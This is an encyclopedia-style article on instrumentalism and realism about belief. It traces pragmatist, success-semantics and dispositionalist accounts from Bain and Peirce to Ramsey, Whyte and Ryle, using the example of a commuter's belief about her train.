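# Instrumentalism and realism about belief: whether beliefs are only tools for action

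## What is in dispute when a belief is called a tool

In the philosophy of mind, a belief is the attitude of taking something to be the case. Instrumentalism about belief is a family of views that treat beliefs as tools. Some instrumentalists think beliefs are tools for the believer, who needs them to reach goals. Others think they are tools for an observer, who ascribes beliefs to people to predict what they will do. Belief realism, the opposing view, holds that beliefs are real states of the believer that help cause action, so talk of belief does more than summarise how people act.

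Other parts of philosophy depend on how this dispute is resolved. Epistemology, the theory of knowledge, studies when beliefs are justified, and part of the mind–body problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), is whether and how a purely physical organism can have beliefs. The dispute took its modern form in the 1980s and has recently revived. Agata Machcewicz-Grad and Maciej Tarnowski describe the revival in their introduction to *Unreal Beliefs* (2025), an issue of the journal Studia Semiotyczne about Krzysztof Posłajko's 2024 book of the same name. In *Belief* (2025), Mandelbaum and Ballarini call the present "something of a renaissance period" for work on the subject.

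### One belief about a train

Ruth read a timetable a week ago and believes that her train leaves at 9:10. She still believes it this morning while she is brushing her teeth and not thinking about trains. In the philosopher's sense, a person can believe something without thinking about it at the time. Mandelbaum and Ballarini remark that people use the English phrase "I believe" to express faith-like conviction and also to express doubt. Belief in the philosopher's sense implies neither, and most beliefs are as mundane as Ruth's.

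The content of Ruth's belief is that the train leaves at 9:10. Content is what makes a belief true or false, and other attitudes can share it. Ruth's brother, stuck in traffic, hopes that the train leaves at 9:10. His hope and her belief differ in how they relate to the facts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true exactly when things are as the believer takes them to be, while a desire is satisfied exactly when things turn out as the person wants. Hope resembles desire in this respect. If the train leaves at 9:02, Ruth was wrong about the departure time, while her brother is disappointed but made no error in hoping.

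A disposition is a readiness to respond in a certain way under particular conditions. Salt in a dry cupboard is already soluble, because it would dissolve if someone dropped it in water. Ruth has several dispositions concerning the 9:10 train. On working days she leaves the house at 8:45. If a neighbour asks when the train goes, she answers "ten past nine". If she found the platform deserted at 9:05, she would be surprised. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a person's belief that there is beer in the fridge in the same way. The person goes to the fridge when thirsty for a beer, says "yes" when asked whether there is any, and shows surprise on finding none. Schwitzgebel also counts dispositions that nobody else can observe, such as a readiness to *feel* surprise or to draw a conclusion privately.

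Ruth's belief can also be described as a mental representation, an inner state that stands for something, accurately or inaccurately. When she read the timetable, she may have formed a lasting record that the train leaves at 9:10, which she retrieves when she looks at the clock and uses to work out what to do. Some philosophers think of such a record as a sentence in an internal code, others as something more like a map. This description and the one in terms of dispositions could both be correct. Schwitzgebel, who favours dispositions, allows that a matching record might turn out to be present whenever someone believes something, but he denies that believing consists in having the record.

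Finally, Ruth is not certain, because she knows that operators change their timetables. A credence is a degree of belief, which philosophers usually write as a number from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). If Ruth thinks the train is nine times as likely to leave at 9:10 as not, her credence that it will is 0.9. The standard way to give such a number a meaning is through betting. A bet that pays $1 if the train leaves at 9:10 and nothing otherwise is worth 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $0, or 90 cents, to Ruth, and that is the most she would pay for it. Some philosophers prefer to say that it is the most she *should* pay, since people do not always bet as they should.

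Lotteries suggest that believing something is not just having a high credence in it. If Ruth has a ticket in a large fair lottery, her credence that she will lose may be 0.9999. Yet many people find it natural to say that she does not flatly believe she will lose, because she regards the matter as open until the draw. If they are right, Ruth is more confident that she will lose than she is of something she does believe about the train.

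### Three claims that go by one name

Someone who calls Ruth's belief a tool could mean any of three things. The first is that believing the train leaves at 9:10 is nothing more than being ready to act as if it does. The second is that ascribing a belief to someone is only a way of predicting what they will do. On this view, when Ruth's husband says she thinks the train leaves at 9:10, the remark only helps him predict that she will be out of the door by quarter to nine. The third is that Ruth's belief is good to the extent that it serves her goals, such as getting to work.

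Each of the three claims has a mild form that hardly anyone rejects. Believing something typically disposes a person to act as if it were true, ascribing beliefs helps with prediction, and accurate beliefs about trains help people get to work. Philosophers dispute the strong forms, which add "and nothing more". The evidence for the mild forms does not establish that addition, and accepting one strong form does not commit someone to the other two.

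Suppose that believing is a readiness to act. Salt is soluble whether or not a chemist makes predictions about it. Ruth is likewise ready to turn up for a 9:10 train whether or not anybody ascribes that readiness to her. Anyone who does ascribe it states a fact about her that would hold even if nobody had any use for it. The supposition also leaves open what makes a belief good. One can still say that Ruth's readiness is correct only if there is a 9:10 train, however her morning goes.

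The claim about ascription can also stand alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a "hard" and a "soft" version of it. A hard instrumentalist denies that beliefs exist in any sense but keeps talking about them because the talk is useful. Such a person agrees that Ruth is ready to leave at 8:45 but denies that this readiness, or anything else about her, *is* a belief. A soft instrumentalist grants beliefs the kind of reality that the equator has. The equator isn't a physical line on the ground, but saying that a country lies on it tells us something true about the country's location. The soft version fits well with the view that believing is a readiness to act, which is probably one reason people conflate the two. Neither version needs a view about the merit of beliefs, because bad beliefs are as useful for prediction as good ones. If Ruth's husband learns that the operator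 has moved the train to 9:02, he can use her outdated belief to predict that she will miss it.

As for merit, imagine that Ruth is always ten minutes late. Her husband tells her that the train leaves at 9:00. She believes him, hurries, reaches the platform at 9:08 and catches the 9:10. A convinced belief realist can accept all of this, including that Ruth had an inner state with a false content and that this state got her to the station. The same realist can add that, for someone like Ruth, the false belief was the better one to have. That is instrumentalism about what makes a belief good combined with realism about what a belief is. (Epistemic instrumentalism, on which reasons to believe in line with the evidence come from the goals that doing so serves, is a relative of this position.)

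The claims can still bear on one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neil Van Leeuwen distinguishes "mundane" beliefs, such as that class is at 2 p.m., from "groupish" ones, which work well if they signal membership of a group, regardless of truth. He concludes that the two differ enough in their causes and effects to be distinct kinds of attitude. His argument about what beliefs are starts partly from what makes them work well, but moving from one claim to the other does require an argument.

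### What belief realism adds

According to the belief realist, Ruth has an internal state with the content that the train leaves at 9:10, and this state is one of the causes of her leaving the house at 8:45. In the Studia Semiotyczne introduction, Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski describe this view more fully. Beliefs, on this view, are discrete representations that people store internally and that cause behaviour "in virtue of their content". Posłajko attributes the view to common sense and wants to revise it.

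The realist holds that beliefs cause action because of their content. A printed timetable can stop a table from wobbling whatever times are on it, but the times matter when Ruth uses it to catch a train. Beliefs, on this view, work as the timetable does for Ruth. She leaves when she does because the content of her state is that the train leaves at 9:10, and not merely because something is going on in her brain.

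"Realism" about belief has a broad and a narrow sense. Mandelbaum and Ballarini use the word broadly, for any view on which there are beliefs, in contrast to eliminativism, which denies that there are any. A person who identifies Ruth's belief with a pattern of dispositions is therefore a realist too. They call this person a superficialist, a term they take from Schwitzgebel, who holds that facts about belief lie in what people readily observe and do not depend on the inner architecture of the mind. In the narrow sense, realism holds that a belief is a state that plays a causal role. The most developed version of this view is representationalism, on which believing something is having a mental representation with that content in the right causal role. The line between the two senses is not perfectly sharp, because philosophers disagree about whether a disposition causes the behaviour that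 manifests it. Gilbert Ryle, whose *The Concept of Mind* (1949) is a founding text for the dispositional approach, did not think of dispositions as causes.

### Four things that belief explains

Realists object that if beliefs are only tools, we lose some of the explanations we now give by talking about beliefs. To judge this objection, we need to list those explanations, which together make up "the explanatory content of belief". We use beliefs to explain at least four things: why people act as they do in new circumstances or with new goals, why they make mistakes, how they infer one belief from another, and why they succeed.

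A standing readiness to leave the house at 8:45 would explain Ruth's ordinary mornings, but not the morning when she is running late and calls a taxi at 8:55, or the one when she lingers over her coffee until 9:15 to avoid a colleague who takes the 9:10. The same belief, combined with different wishes and other beliefs, helps explain what she does on all of these mornings. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, presents a contrasting example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which a rat that has fallen ill from a certain food learns to avoid it. We might casually say that the rat believes the food is poisonous, but this "belief" is expressed only in avoiding the food, and ascribing it adds nothing to saying that the food once made the rat ill and the rat now avoids it.

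A person who believes that a substance is poisonous can use that belief in far more ways than the rat can. She may keep her family away from the substance or feed it to them. She may take a little every day to build up resistance, or take just enough to make herself too ill for an appointment she wants to avoid. Her belief is, in Evans's phrase, "at the service of indefinitely many potential projects". Wright adds that we would start to take the rat's beliefs seriously if it moved the food to a rival's feeding place, kept its young away from it and put some in the experimenter's tea. The example counts strongly against equating a belief with one fixed habit. But a belief could still be a large and flexible pattern of dispositions, which might account for the human case as well as an inner record does.

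Beliefs also explain mistakes. Suppose the operator moves the train to 9:02 and Ruth does not hear of it. On Monday she strolls onto the platform at 9:05 and finds it empty. Her false belief explains why her plan failed, and why it failed with Ruth unhurried and three minutes late rather than frantic at the bus stop or an hour early. It also makes the episode a mistake. Salt that fails to dissolve is not mistaken about anything, so those who hold that a belief is a disposition must also explain what it means for such a disposition to be wrong.

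Ruth also draws conclusions from her belief that the train leaves at 9:10. The walk takes twenty minutes, so she has to leave the house by 8:50. The journey takes forty minutes, so she will arrive at 9:50 and can promise a client a meeting at ten. Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe beliefs as "fixed points in deliberation", things a person treats as true while working out something else. Ruth's conclusions depend on the content of her belief. If she believed the train left at 9:40, each of these times would be half an hour later. Some of her conclusions may never lead to action. She might work out over breakfast that her train and her sister's must pass each other near the river, and think no more about it.

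The remaining entry is success. Wrenn (2021), in *Deflating the Success-Truth Connection*, starts from everyday explanations of success. Jack fetched a pail of water because his belief that there was one on the hill was true, and Ruth caught her train because she was right about when it left. We can restate these explanations without the word "true" by saying, for example, that Ruth caught the train because she believed it left at 9:10 and it did leave at 9:10. This suits deflationists about truth, who hold that "true" is a device for repeating and generalising claims and does not name a property that explains anything.

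Critics whom Wrenn discusses reply that the restatement leaves something out. Jack, the father and Ruth appear to have succeeded for the same reason, but their restated explanations have nothing in common, since one is about water, one about puppies and one about a train. The restatement also has trouble accounting for luck. In Will Gamester's example, Jack's pail is empty, but he gets water anyway because a generous stranger will give him some if he goes for the pail. This Jack correctly believes that he can get water by going for the pail, but his success is a coincidence in a way that the ordinary Jack's is not.

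Wrenn accepts that the critics have found a real gap but thinks deflationists can fill it. "Ruth's belief is true" can mean that a certain proposition is true and she happens to believe it, or that her *state* of believing has a true content, whatever that content is. On the second reading, the explanation is general and covers Jack and the father as well as Ruth. Under Wrenn's proposal, deflationists do not have to treat truth as a property with explanatory power of its own. The proposal still requires talk of states of believing and their contents, so an instrumentalist about belief has to find some replacement for those whichever theory of truth is right.

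## Pragmatism: belief as a rule for action and truth as what works

Pragmatism grew out of a discussion group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the early 1870s. Its best-known advocates were two of the group's members, Charles Sanders Peirce and William James, and later John Dewey. Pragmatists are known for two claims that bear on whether beliefs are tools: that a belief is a habit that guides action, and that a belief is true if it works. A person can accept either claim without the other, though the two are easily confused. Engel (2005) argues in *Belief as a Disposition to Act* that Peirce held the first and never accepted the second, while James, who is most associated with the second, never clearly endorsed the first.

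### Bain's thirsty stag

The first claim goes back to the Scottish psychologist Alexander Bain. Earlier philosophers such as David Hume had thought of a belief as an especially vivid idea, which made believing a conscious state. Bain argued in *The Emotions and the Will*, first published in 1859, that belief "has no meaning, except in reference to our actions".

Bain sees no need for belief when a thirsty person drinks water that is already at her lips, because the relief itself keeps her drinking. Belief is needed for steps that bring no relief of their own, such as lifting a cup or walking to a stream. Neither the sight of a distant pool nor running towards it quenches a stag's thirst. The stag keeps running because it expects water at the end, and for Bain this kind of expectation is the original form of belief. He suggests judging the strength of the stag's belief by how close its effort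 in reaching the pool comes to its effort in drinking, and by how much the mere sight of the pool relieves its distress.

In Bain's view, the stag must not only move but also connect two things in nature, the shine and the water. A firm association is not enough for belief either. Readers of the New Testament can hardly hear "Diana of the Ephesians" without thinking "great", but they don't believe that she was. Bain adds that the real opposite of belief is doubt. A traveller at a fork who believes that one road leads home, and disbelieves that the other does, is in the same settled state of mind about both roads and can start walking, which a traveller in doubt can't do.

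Bain finds it harder to explain knowledge that nobody uses. He imagines the stag resting by a lake, not thirsty, and remembering earlier drinks. People store up a great deal of such knowledge, and Bain says he still has to show that "there lurks a tacit appeal to action" in believing it. The obvious answer is that people *would* act on what they know if an occasion arose, which makes belief a lasting readiness to act rather than a present impulse.

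### Peirce on doubt and habit

In a recollection that Engel quotes, Peirce calls pragmatism "scarce more than a corollary" of Bain's definition of belief as "that upon which a man is prepared to act". He says the lawyer Nicholas St. John Green kept pressing this definition on their discussion group.

Peirce, in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), distinguishes belief from doubt in three ways. The two feel different. Doubt is uncomfortable, so people struggle to escape it, whereas they are content to go on believing what they believe. And only belief shapes conduct. The Assassins, a medieval sect, went to their deaths at their leader's command because they believed that obedience would earn them everlasting happiness, and they would not have done so if they had doubted it. A belief puts a person in a condition to behave in a certain way when the occasion comes, though it need not make them act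 at once.

Peirce calls the struggle from doubt to belief "inquiry" and concludes that its only object is to settle opinion. He argues that a firm belief satisfies us completely whether it is true or false, since we think each of our beliefs is true. He therefore rejects the idea that inquiry also aims at *true* opinion.

If so, any way of settling opinion should be good enough, and Peirce considers four. The first is to cling to what one already believes. A friend once begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. Peirce thinks this method fails because people live among others who disagree, and it eventually occurs to them that the others may be just as good judges. The second is for the state to impose a single opinion on everyone, but it can't regulate opinion on every subject, and some citizens will notice that other countries and ages have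 believed otherwise. The third is to adopt whatever seems agreeable to reason, as Peirce accuses metaphysicians of doing, but then opinions change as tastes do. The last is science, in which beliefs depend on things that are as they are whatever anyone thinks of them.

Peirce seems to change his standard partway through. He begins by saying that any firm belief will satisfy us, and ends by recommending the method that lets the facts determine our beliefs. He connects the two with a psychological claim, that people begin to doubt a belief when they see that something other than the facts produced it. This is true of many people but probably not of all, and Peirce partly admits this when he writes of someone who keeps all unsettling evidence out of view for a lifetime, "I do not see what can be said against his doing so".

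*How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, the next paper in the series, published in 1878, gives an everyday example of doubt. Peirce describes reaching into his purse on a horse-drawn tram, finding a five-cent nickel and five coppers, and hesitating for an instant over which to pay with. He treats the hesitation as a small doubt and the decision as a small belief. He says that a belief is something we are aware of, that it quiets a doubt, and that it sets up in us a rule of action, "or, say for short, a habit". On his view, two beliefs that produce the same habits are one belief, just as a tune is the same tune in another key. Whether two habits are the same depends on how they would lead someone to act in any possible circumstances, however improbable.

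Peirce derives from this his rule for making ideas clear, which later writers call the pragmatic maxim. According to the maxim, our whole idea of a thing is our idea of the effects we take it to have, counting only effects that might conceivably matter in practice. To call something hard, for example, is to say that many other substances will not scratch it. Peirce also concludes that Catholics and Protestants who agree about all the effects of the communion bread and wine on the senses only imagine that they disagree about what the bread and wine are.

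Peirce then imagines a diamond that forms inside a cushion of soft cotton and stays there until it burns up, without anything ever pressing on it. In 1878 he says that calling this diamond soft would not be false, only a clumsy way of arranging our language. His answer matters for belief, because a belief may also go untested. Suppose Ruth, the commuter of the previous section, once memorised the time of a night train in a country she never visited, and nobody ever asked her about it. If a habit consists in what would happen, and what would happen is a matter of wording, then there is no fact about whether she believed that the train left at that time. In the later writings that Engel cites, Peirce instead treats a habit as a real potentiality with a general law behind it, even if nothing ever brings it out. On that view, it is a fact that the diamond was hard and that Ruth had her belief.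 This puts the later Peirce nearer to belief realism than the slogan "belief is a rule for action" suggests.

Many habits, such as always putting the left leg into one's trousers first, are not beliefs. Peirce's answer, in a passage that Engel quotes, is that a belief also operates in the imagination. Someone who believes that fire is dangerous, and imagines a fire breaking out beside her, imagines herself jumping back. What people rehearse in imagination also affects what they do if the situation becomes real. In 1904 Peirce added a second condition, that to believe a proposition is to have a habit of acting in ways that will bring the desired results only if the proposition is true. He thus built truth and success into his account of belief, though he did not equate the two.

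### Whether truth is what works

For Peirce, the truth is the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". He allows that human perversity may delay this agreement indefinitely, and that people might even accept another opinion for as long as the human race lasts. That opinion would still be false, because investigation carried far enough would have led to a different one.

James's *Pragmatism* (1907) begins with the dictionary definition of truth as the agreement of our ideas with reality, and asks what this agreement amounts to in practice. In his example, someone lost and starving in the woods finds what looks like a cow-path, thinks of a house at the end of it, follows it and saves himself. For James, the idea agreed with reality in that it led him to the house, and we can say either that it was useful because it was true or that it was true because it was useful.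 He generalises that the true is only "the expedient in the way of our thinking", by which he means expedient in the long run and on the whole.

So far, James and Peirce sound close. Peirce had written in 1877 that truth differs from falsehood simply in that, if we act on it, it should "carry us to the point we aim at and not astray". They differ over which effects count. James thought that if theological ideas prove valuable for concrete life, they are true to that extent. Peirce had described a man who feels certain that he will go straight to heaven. If death is annihilation, this man enjoys "a cheap pleasure" that no disappointment will follow. The belief works for him until he dies, but Peirce still treats it as false. According to Engel, James judged a thought by its actual consequences, including practical ones, while Peirce looked to the consequences it would have under all sorts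 of conditions and counted only those that bear on inquiry. James also argued that people may sometimes believe beyond the evidence, an argument Peirce called "suicidal". By 1905 Peirce had renamed his doctrine "pragmaticism", a word he hoped was too ugly for anyone to steal.

Peirce's separation of truth from practice created a problem for his theory of belief. In 1898, in lines that Engel also quotes, he declared that belief has no place in science, because belief is willingness to act and pure science has nothing to do with action. Twenty years earlier he had recommended science as the best way to arrive at beliefs. If scientists don't believe their results, they must have some other attitude to them, and a theory of belief as habit doesn't explain what that attitude is.

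### Useful falsehoods

Bain's definition was of belief. According to Engel, the British philosopher F. H. Bradley suspected in 1905 that the pragmatists had gone beyond it "by simply writing 'truth' for 'belief'". Bertrand Russell and G. E. Moore soon explained what was wrong with the substitution.

Some false beliefs are useful. Suppose Ruth misreads the timetable and thinks her train leaves at 9:30. Her mistake saves her life, because she misses the 9:10, which derails and kills everyone in her usual carriage. There are also truths that are no use to anyone, such as the exact number of bristles in her toothbrush. Moore made both points against James and added that a belief's usefulness can change over time without changing its truth. The belief that Julius Caesar was murdered, for example, stays true whether or not people have a use for it.

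Russell objected that if a true belief is one that it pays to have, as James held, we must find out whether a belief pays before we can say whether it is true, and that is usually the harder question. He remarked that it is easier to settle whether popes have always been infallible than whether the effects of thinking them so are good on the whole. James's theory also leads to a regress, because "it pays to believe this" is another belief, whose truth consists in its paying to believe *that*, and so on. Russell suspected that James had confused a sign of truth with its meaning. A library's catalogue is a good guide to whether the library has a certain book, but "the book is in the library" does not mean "the catalogue lists the book".

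James protested in 1909 that he had never meant to reduce truth to utility in this way. He said "expedient" covered fitting in with one's other beliefs and with all later experience, and Ruth's belief about a 9:30 train would fail that test when she looked at the departure board. He also denied that believers have to work out whether a belief is useful. Usefulness, he said, explains from outside why people have beliefs and value true ones, but believers need not use it as a premise. This second reply deals with the regress. The first is less satisfactory, because the more James includes in "working", the more it involves matching what trains actually do, which is what his critics meant by truth.

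Dewey's version of pragmatism does better here. He thought of ideas as instruments, or plans for dealing with an unsettled situation. Ruth reaches the platform at 9:05 and finds it empty. The idea that the operator has moved the train to 9:02 leads her to check the board, and if the board shows 9:02, the situation is no longer puzzling. In *Logic: The Theory of Inquiry* (1938), Dewey said that such an inquiry, properly carried out, ends in "warranted assertibility". Ruth is entitled to assert her conclusion, though later inquiry may correct it.

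In *A History of Western Philosophy* (1945), Russell criticises Dewey's view by imagining that he asks one of Dewey's followers whether he had coffee with his breakfast. An ordinary person would try to remember. The follower has to make himself believe that he had coffee and observe the consequences, then do the same with the belief that he had none, and finally see which he found more satisfactory. Dewey had in effect already answered this objection. He counts only the consequences of operations someone carries out to solve the problem at hand, such as looking for a cup in the sink, and not the consequences of merely *having* the belief. Ruth escaped the derailment because she believed that the train left at 9:30, but her escape did not test whether it did, so on Dewey's account it never counted in favour of the belief.

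But warrant also differs from truth. If the operator changes the timetable overnight, Ruth's husband may be warranted in asserting what he carefully checked yesterday and still be wrong. Dewey largely accepted this, and when he needed a definition of truth, he went back to Peirce's.

### Ramsey's chicken

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, used the pragmatist idea differently in his opening paper for the symposium *Facts and Propositions* (1927), to which Moore replied. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*, he was initially inspired by reading Peirce and Russell's *Analysis of Mind* (1921). Russell had discussed the view that people believe a content when it makes them move. Someone told to suppose that an escaped tiger is coming along the street has the same images in mind as someone told that one really is, but acts very differently.

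Ramsey thought there was no separate problem of truth. To say "it is true that Caesar was murdered" is to say that Caesar was murdered, perhaps with more emphasis. "He is always right" looks harder to paraphrase, but it means that, for any *p*, if he asserts *p*, then *p*. We still have to explain what makes a person's judgement a judgement *that Caesar was murdered*, rather than one with some other content. Once we have explained this, we also know that the judgement is true if Caesar was murdered. Ramsey explained content in terms of usefulness, which James had tried to use to explain truth.

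Ramsey's example is a chicken that has stopped eating a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. We might say the chicken believes that these caterpillars are poisonous. Avoiding them spares it a stomach upset if they are poisonous, but makes it miss a good dinner if they aren't. So the chicken's behaviour is useful if, and only if, the caterpillars are poisonous. Ramsey suggests that this condition gives the belief its content. In general, any actions that are useful if and only if *p* might count as a belief that *p*.

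He draws a consequence in a footnote. Suppose that to believe *p* is to do things that are useful if and only if *p*. Then to say that it is useful to believe *p* is to say that it is useful to do those things, and it is useful to do them exactly when *p*. So for beliefs of this simple kind, the useful ones are the true ones, as James had wanted. But this result follows from an account of what the belief is about, and it concerns the usefulness of specific actions, not comfort or lucky escapes from derailments.

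The example also suggests how a disposition can be mistaken. The chicken's disposition is wrong when it makes the chicken miss a meal. The solubility of salt can't be mistaken in this way, because salt has no needs and so nothing can go badly for it.

Ramsey did not offer this as a theory of human belief. The chicken is much like Evans's rat, whose "belief" showed only in its avoiding one food, and Ramsey said he preferred to discuss beliefs that people express in words. He suggested that such a belief consists of words in the mind together with a feeling of belief or disbelief. But he thought the feelings mattered only for their effects. He asked why anyone would want to feel belief towards a sentence when things were as it described, unless that feeling tended to have more satisfactory effects than its alternative. He counted disbelieving *p* and believing *not-p* as the same attitude because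 they share many causes and effects. Moore replied that Ramsey was very likely right to see two distinct kinds of fact here, but that he himself had never found cogent evidence for it.

For more complicated beliefs, Ramsey counts possibilities. If *n* simple propositions are each either true or false, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, and to believe something is to rule some of them out. Say Ruth believes that either the bus or the tram is running. Of the four combinations, she rules out only the one in which neither is running. "Very roughly", Ramsey says, a thinker ignores the possibilities she has rejected when she acts, so Ruth goes to the stop without booking a taxi. He admits that he doesn't know how to make this accurate.

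The scheme gives a neat account of inference. A conclusion follows from a premise when the conclusion leaves open every possibility that the premise does. So if Ruth learns that the bus is running, she can infer that the bus or the tram is running. But the scheme has an awkward result for mathematics. The sentence "*p* or not-*p*" rules nothing out, so for Ramsey it expresses no belief. He thinks the same of all the propositions of logic and pure mathematics, although a student who follows the proof of a theorem seems to gain a new belief.

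Ramsey ends by saying that the essence of pragmatism is to define a sentence's meaning by the actions that asserting it would lead to, or, more vaguely, by its possible causes and effects. He writes, "Of this I feel certain, but of nothing more definite."

### Success semantics

In 1990 the philosopher J. T. Whyte turned the remark about the chicken into a general theory, now known as success semantics. A belief's truth condition is what has to be the case for the belief to be true. According to Whyte, it is the condition which guarantees that, for any desire, the action the belief and the desire would together cause will fulfil that desire.

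Engel considers a man who goes out without his umbrella. If it rains, his action fails if he wanted to stay dry but succeeds if he wanted to dance in the rain. One action with one desire behind it therefore cannot settle what he believes. This is why, on this theory, what he believes depends on the condition that makes his actions succeed given any desire.

Ruth's belief that her train leaves at 9:10 can serve as a worked case. She lives twenty minutes' walk from the station.

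| What Ruth wants | What she does, given her belief | Departure times for which it works |
|---|---|---|
| To catch the train | Leaves home at 8:45 and is on the platform at 9:05 | Any time after 9:05 |
| To avoid a colleague who always takes it | Leaves home at 9:15 and is on the platform at 9:35 | Any time before 9:35 |
| To film it pulling out, with one minute of battery left | Switches her camera on at 9:10 | 9:10 |

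Ruth believes that the train leaves at 9:10, the only departure time for which all three actions work. From the first row alone, we might conclude that she believes only that it leaves some time after 9:05, and the second row is no more exact. On this theory, what she believes must also be the least demanding condition that guarantees success. "The train leaves at 9:10 and Mars has two moons" would guarantee success just as well, but Ruth may have no views about Mars.

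The case also shows why the chicken's belief seems so thin. An animal with only one use for a piece of information gives us only one row, so there may be no fact about exactly what it believes. A belief that a person can use in many projects has more definite content.

Engel notes that the theory works only for full belief. Suppose he is only 50% confident that a distant bar serves a good caipirinha, and stays at his hotel to save energy. Whether staying in succeeds doesn't depend on what the bar serves. Ramsey had a separate method for measuring degrees of belief through bets, but it works only if we already know what the beliefs are about.

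### The flooded street

Robert Brandom objected in 1994 that no single belief guarantees success. Ruth may be right that her train leaves at 9:10 and still miss it because her kitchen clock is ten minutes slow, or because the footbridge is closed and the walk takes half an hour. She relies on many beliefs at once when she acts.

A defender can say that Ruth is guaranteed to succeed if *all* the beliefs she acts on are true. To find out what one of them contributes, we keep it fixed and vary the others. Her belief about the train can combine with a belief about walking or taxis, and in every combination success requires the train to leave at 9:10. This is like solving several equations for one unknown, and it seems to work in principle.

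It doesn't remove the difficulty, because Ruth has never thought about some obstacles. If a water main bursts and floods her street, she misses the train even though none of her beliefs about clocks, distances or trains was false. To keep the guarantee, we would have to credit her with a belief that nothing will get in her way. Some defenders say that she holds such beliefs implicitly, meaning that she would be justified in forming them if the question came up. But endlessly many things might go wrong, so the theory needs an endless supply of implicit beliefs to fix the content of one ordinary belief, and those implicit beliefs are more obscure than the belief they are meant to explain.

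Simon Blackburn gives up the guarantee and asks instead what explains successes. Roughly, an element of someone's thinking refers to a thing if the actions based on that element, when they succeed, succeed partly because of something about the thing. *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* illustrates this type of view with the concept of snow, which refers to snow because of its distinctive role in helping snow-related actions to succeed. The burst main is not a problem for this approach, since it explains a failure. The pavement and Ruth's shoes also help to explain her successes, but she sometimes takes a taxi or wears other shoes, whereas the train figures in every success that her thoughts about the train bring her. Blackburn's is probably the most promising repair, but it loses a good deal of the original precision, because "partly because of" is much vaguer than "guarantees".

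Bence Nanay ties content closely to success, but in perceptual states rather than beliefs. When someone reaches for a cup, a perceptual state guides the hand by representing the cup's position, size and likely weight. Nanay calls such states pragmatic representations. They occur immediately before the action, so few other beliefs come between them and its success. If the state misrepresents the cup's size, the grip fails. Accuracy still doesn't ensure success, since someone might jog the person's elbow. Nanay's proposal may be right about reaching and grasping, but a state that guides a hand towards a cup is very different from a belief about a timetable, so the content of Ruth's belief still needs another explanation.

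### Whether success can define what explains it

This account of truth also faces a charge of circularity. We say that Ruth caught her train because her belief was true. If a true belief is just one that leads to success, then we have said that she succeeded because she had the sort of belief that leads to success. This looks no better than the explanation Molière mocked, in which doctors say that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

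Defenders of success semantics can use the deflationist's restatement, in which Ruth caught Tuesday's train because she believed it left at 9:10 and it did. This explanation is compatible with success semantics, which explains what makes her belief a belief that the train left at 9:10 by everything it would lead her to do, given many different desires. Those dispositions don't determine when the train left on Tuesday. Similarly, we may call something the front-door key because it opens the front door, and still explain why the door opened this morning by the shape of the key.

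The theory faces another circularity, which is harder to avoid. An action succeeds when it fulfils a desire, but desires, such as Ruth's desire *to catch the train*, have content too. A theory that explains the content of beliefs by the fulfilment of desires therefore needs an independent account of what fulfils a desire. Whyte proposed that a desire is fulfilled by the state of affairs that normally makes it go away and reinforces the behaviour that produced that state. This works for thirst, which drinking removes, but not for the wish that one's grandchildren flourish after one's death, because the person who had the wish is dead by the time it is fulfilled.

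Even if defenders can solve this problem, success semantics gives little support to anyone who denies that beliefs are real. In Whyte's formula, a belief combines with a desire to *cause* an action. A belief realist could accept the whole theory. It explains a belief's content by its use, but it assumes that there is a state of Ruth to be used, and that this same state helps cause her to hurry for the train, avoid her colleague and film.

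## Dispositionalism: belief as a pattern of readiness to act, think and feel

Success semantics assumes that Ruth has a state that makes her hurry for the train on one morning and avoid it on another. Dispositionalists think we don't need this assumption. On their view, to believe that the train leaves at 9:10 is to have a certain pattern of dispositions, whatever produces it.

The best argument for this view rests on two cases. In the first, Ruth has all the dispositions we associate with believing that the train leaves at 9:10, from setting out at 8:45 to working out that she will arrive at 9:50, but a neurologist finds nothing in her brain that resembles a stored record of the departure time. Most of us would conclude that brains work differently from how we had imagined, not that Ruth lacked the belief. In the second, the neurologist finds a perfect record, but Ruth never acts on it,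 draws no conclusions from it and would sincerely deny that the train leaves at 9:10. It would be odd to insist that she believes it anyway. Believing therefore seems to consist in having the dispositions, with or without a stored record.

The strength of this argument depends on its list of dispositions. Behaviourists tried to use a short list and failed, which is why later dispositionalists wanted a longer one.

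### Ryle's skater

In *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle attacked the picture of the mind as a "ghost in the machine", a hidden inner agent behind what a person visibly does. One of his examples is the belief that the ice is dangerously thin. A skater who believes this tells herself and others so, objects when someone denies it and draws conclusions from it. She also skates warily and is prone "to shudder, to dwell in imagination on possible disasters". Ryle called such a belief a multi-track disposition, meaning one that shows itself in many ways, unlike the solubility of salt, which shows itself only in dissolving, or the single fixed habit of Evans's rat.

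Logical behaviourists held the stricter view that we could in principle translate everything we say about minds into statements about actual or potential outward behaviour. Readers usually count Ryle among them, but Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, points out that Ryle also wrote of "silent colloquies" and of tunes running through a person's head, which nobody else can hear. The strict version is attractive because, if a belief were only a readiness for outward behaviour, there would be no mystery about how a physical body can have beliefs or how we find out about other people's.

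### The aunt, the spartans and the lookup table

In 1957 Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach both objected that no behaviour follows from a belief alone. Suppose Geronimo believes that his aunt will arrive at the station in twenty-five minutes. He is disposed to go there if he wants to meet her and has a fair idea of the way. If he can't stand her, the same belief may lead him to leave town. A behaviourist can add the condition "if he wants to meet her", but wanting is a mental state too, so it also needs translating into behaviour. That translation has to mention belief again, because wanting to meet his aunt disposes Geronimo to go to the station only if he believes that she will be there. *Some objections to behaviorism* (Speaks 2006) describes the general difficulty as fully analysing one mental property without appealing to others.

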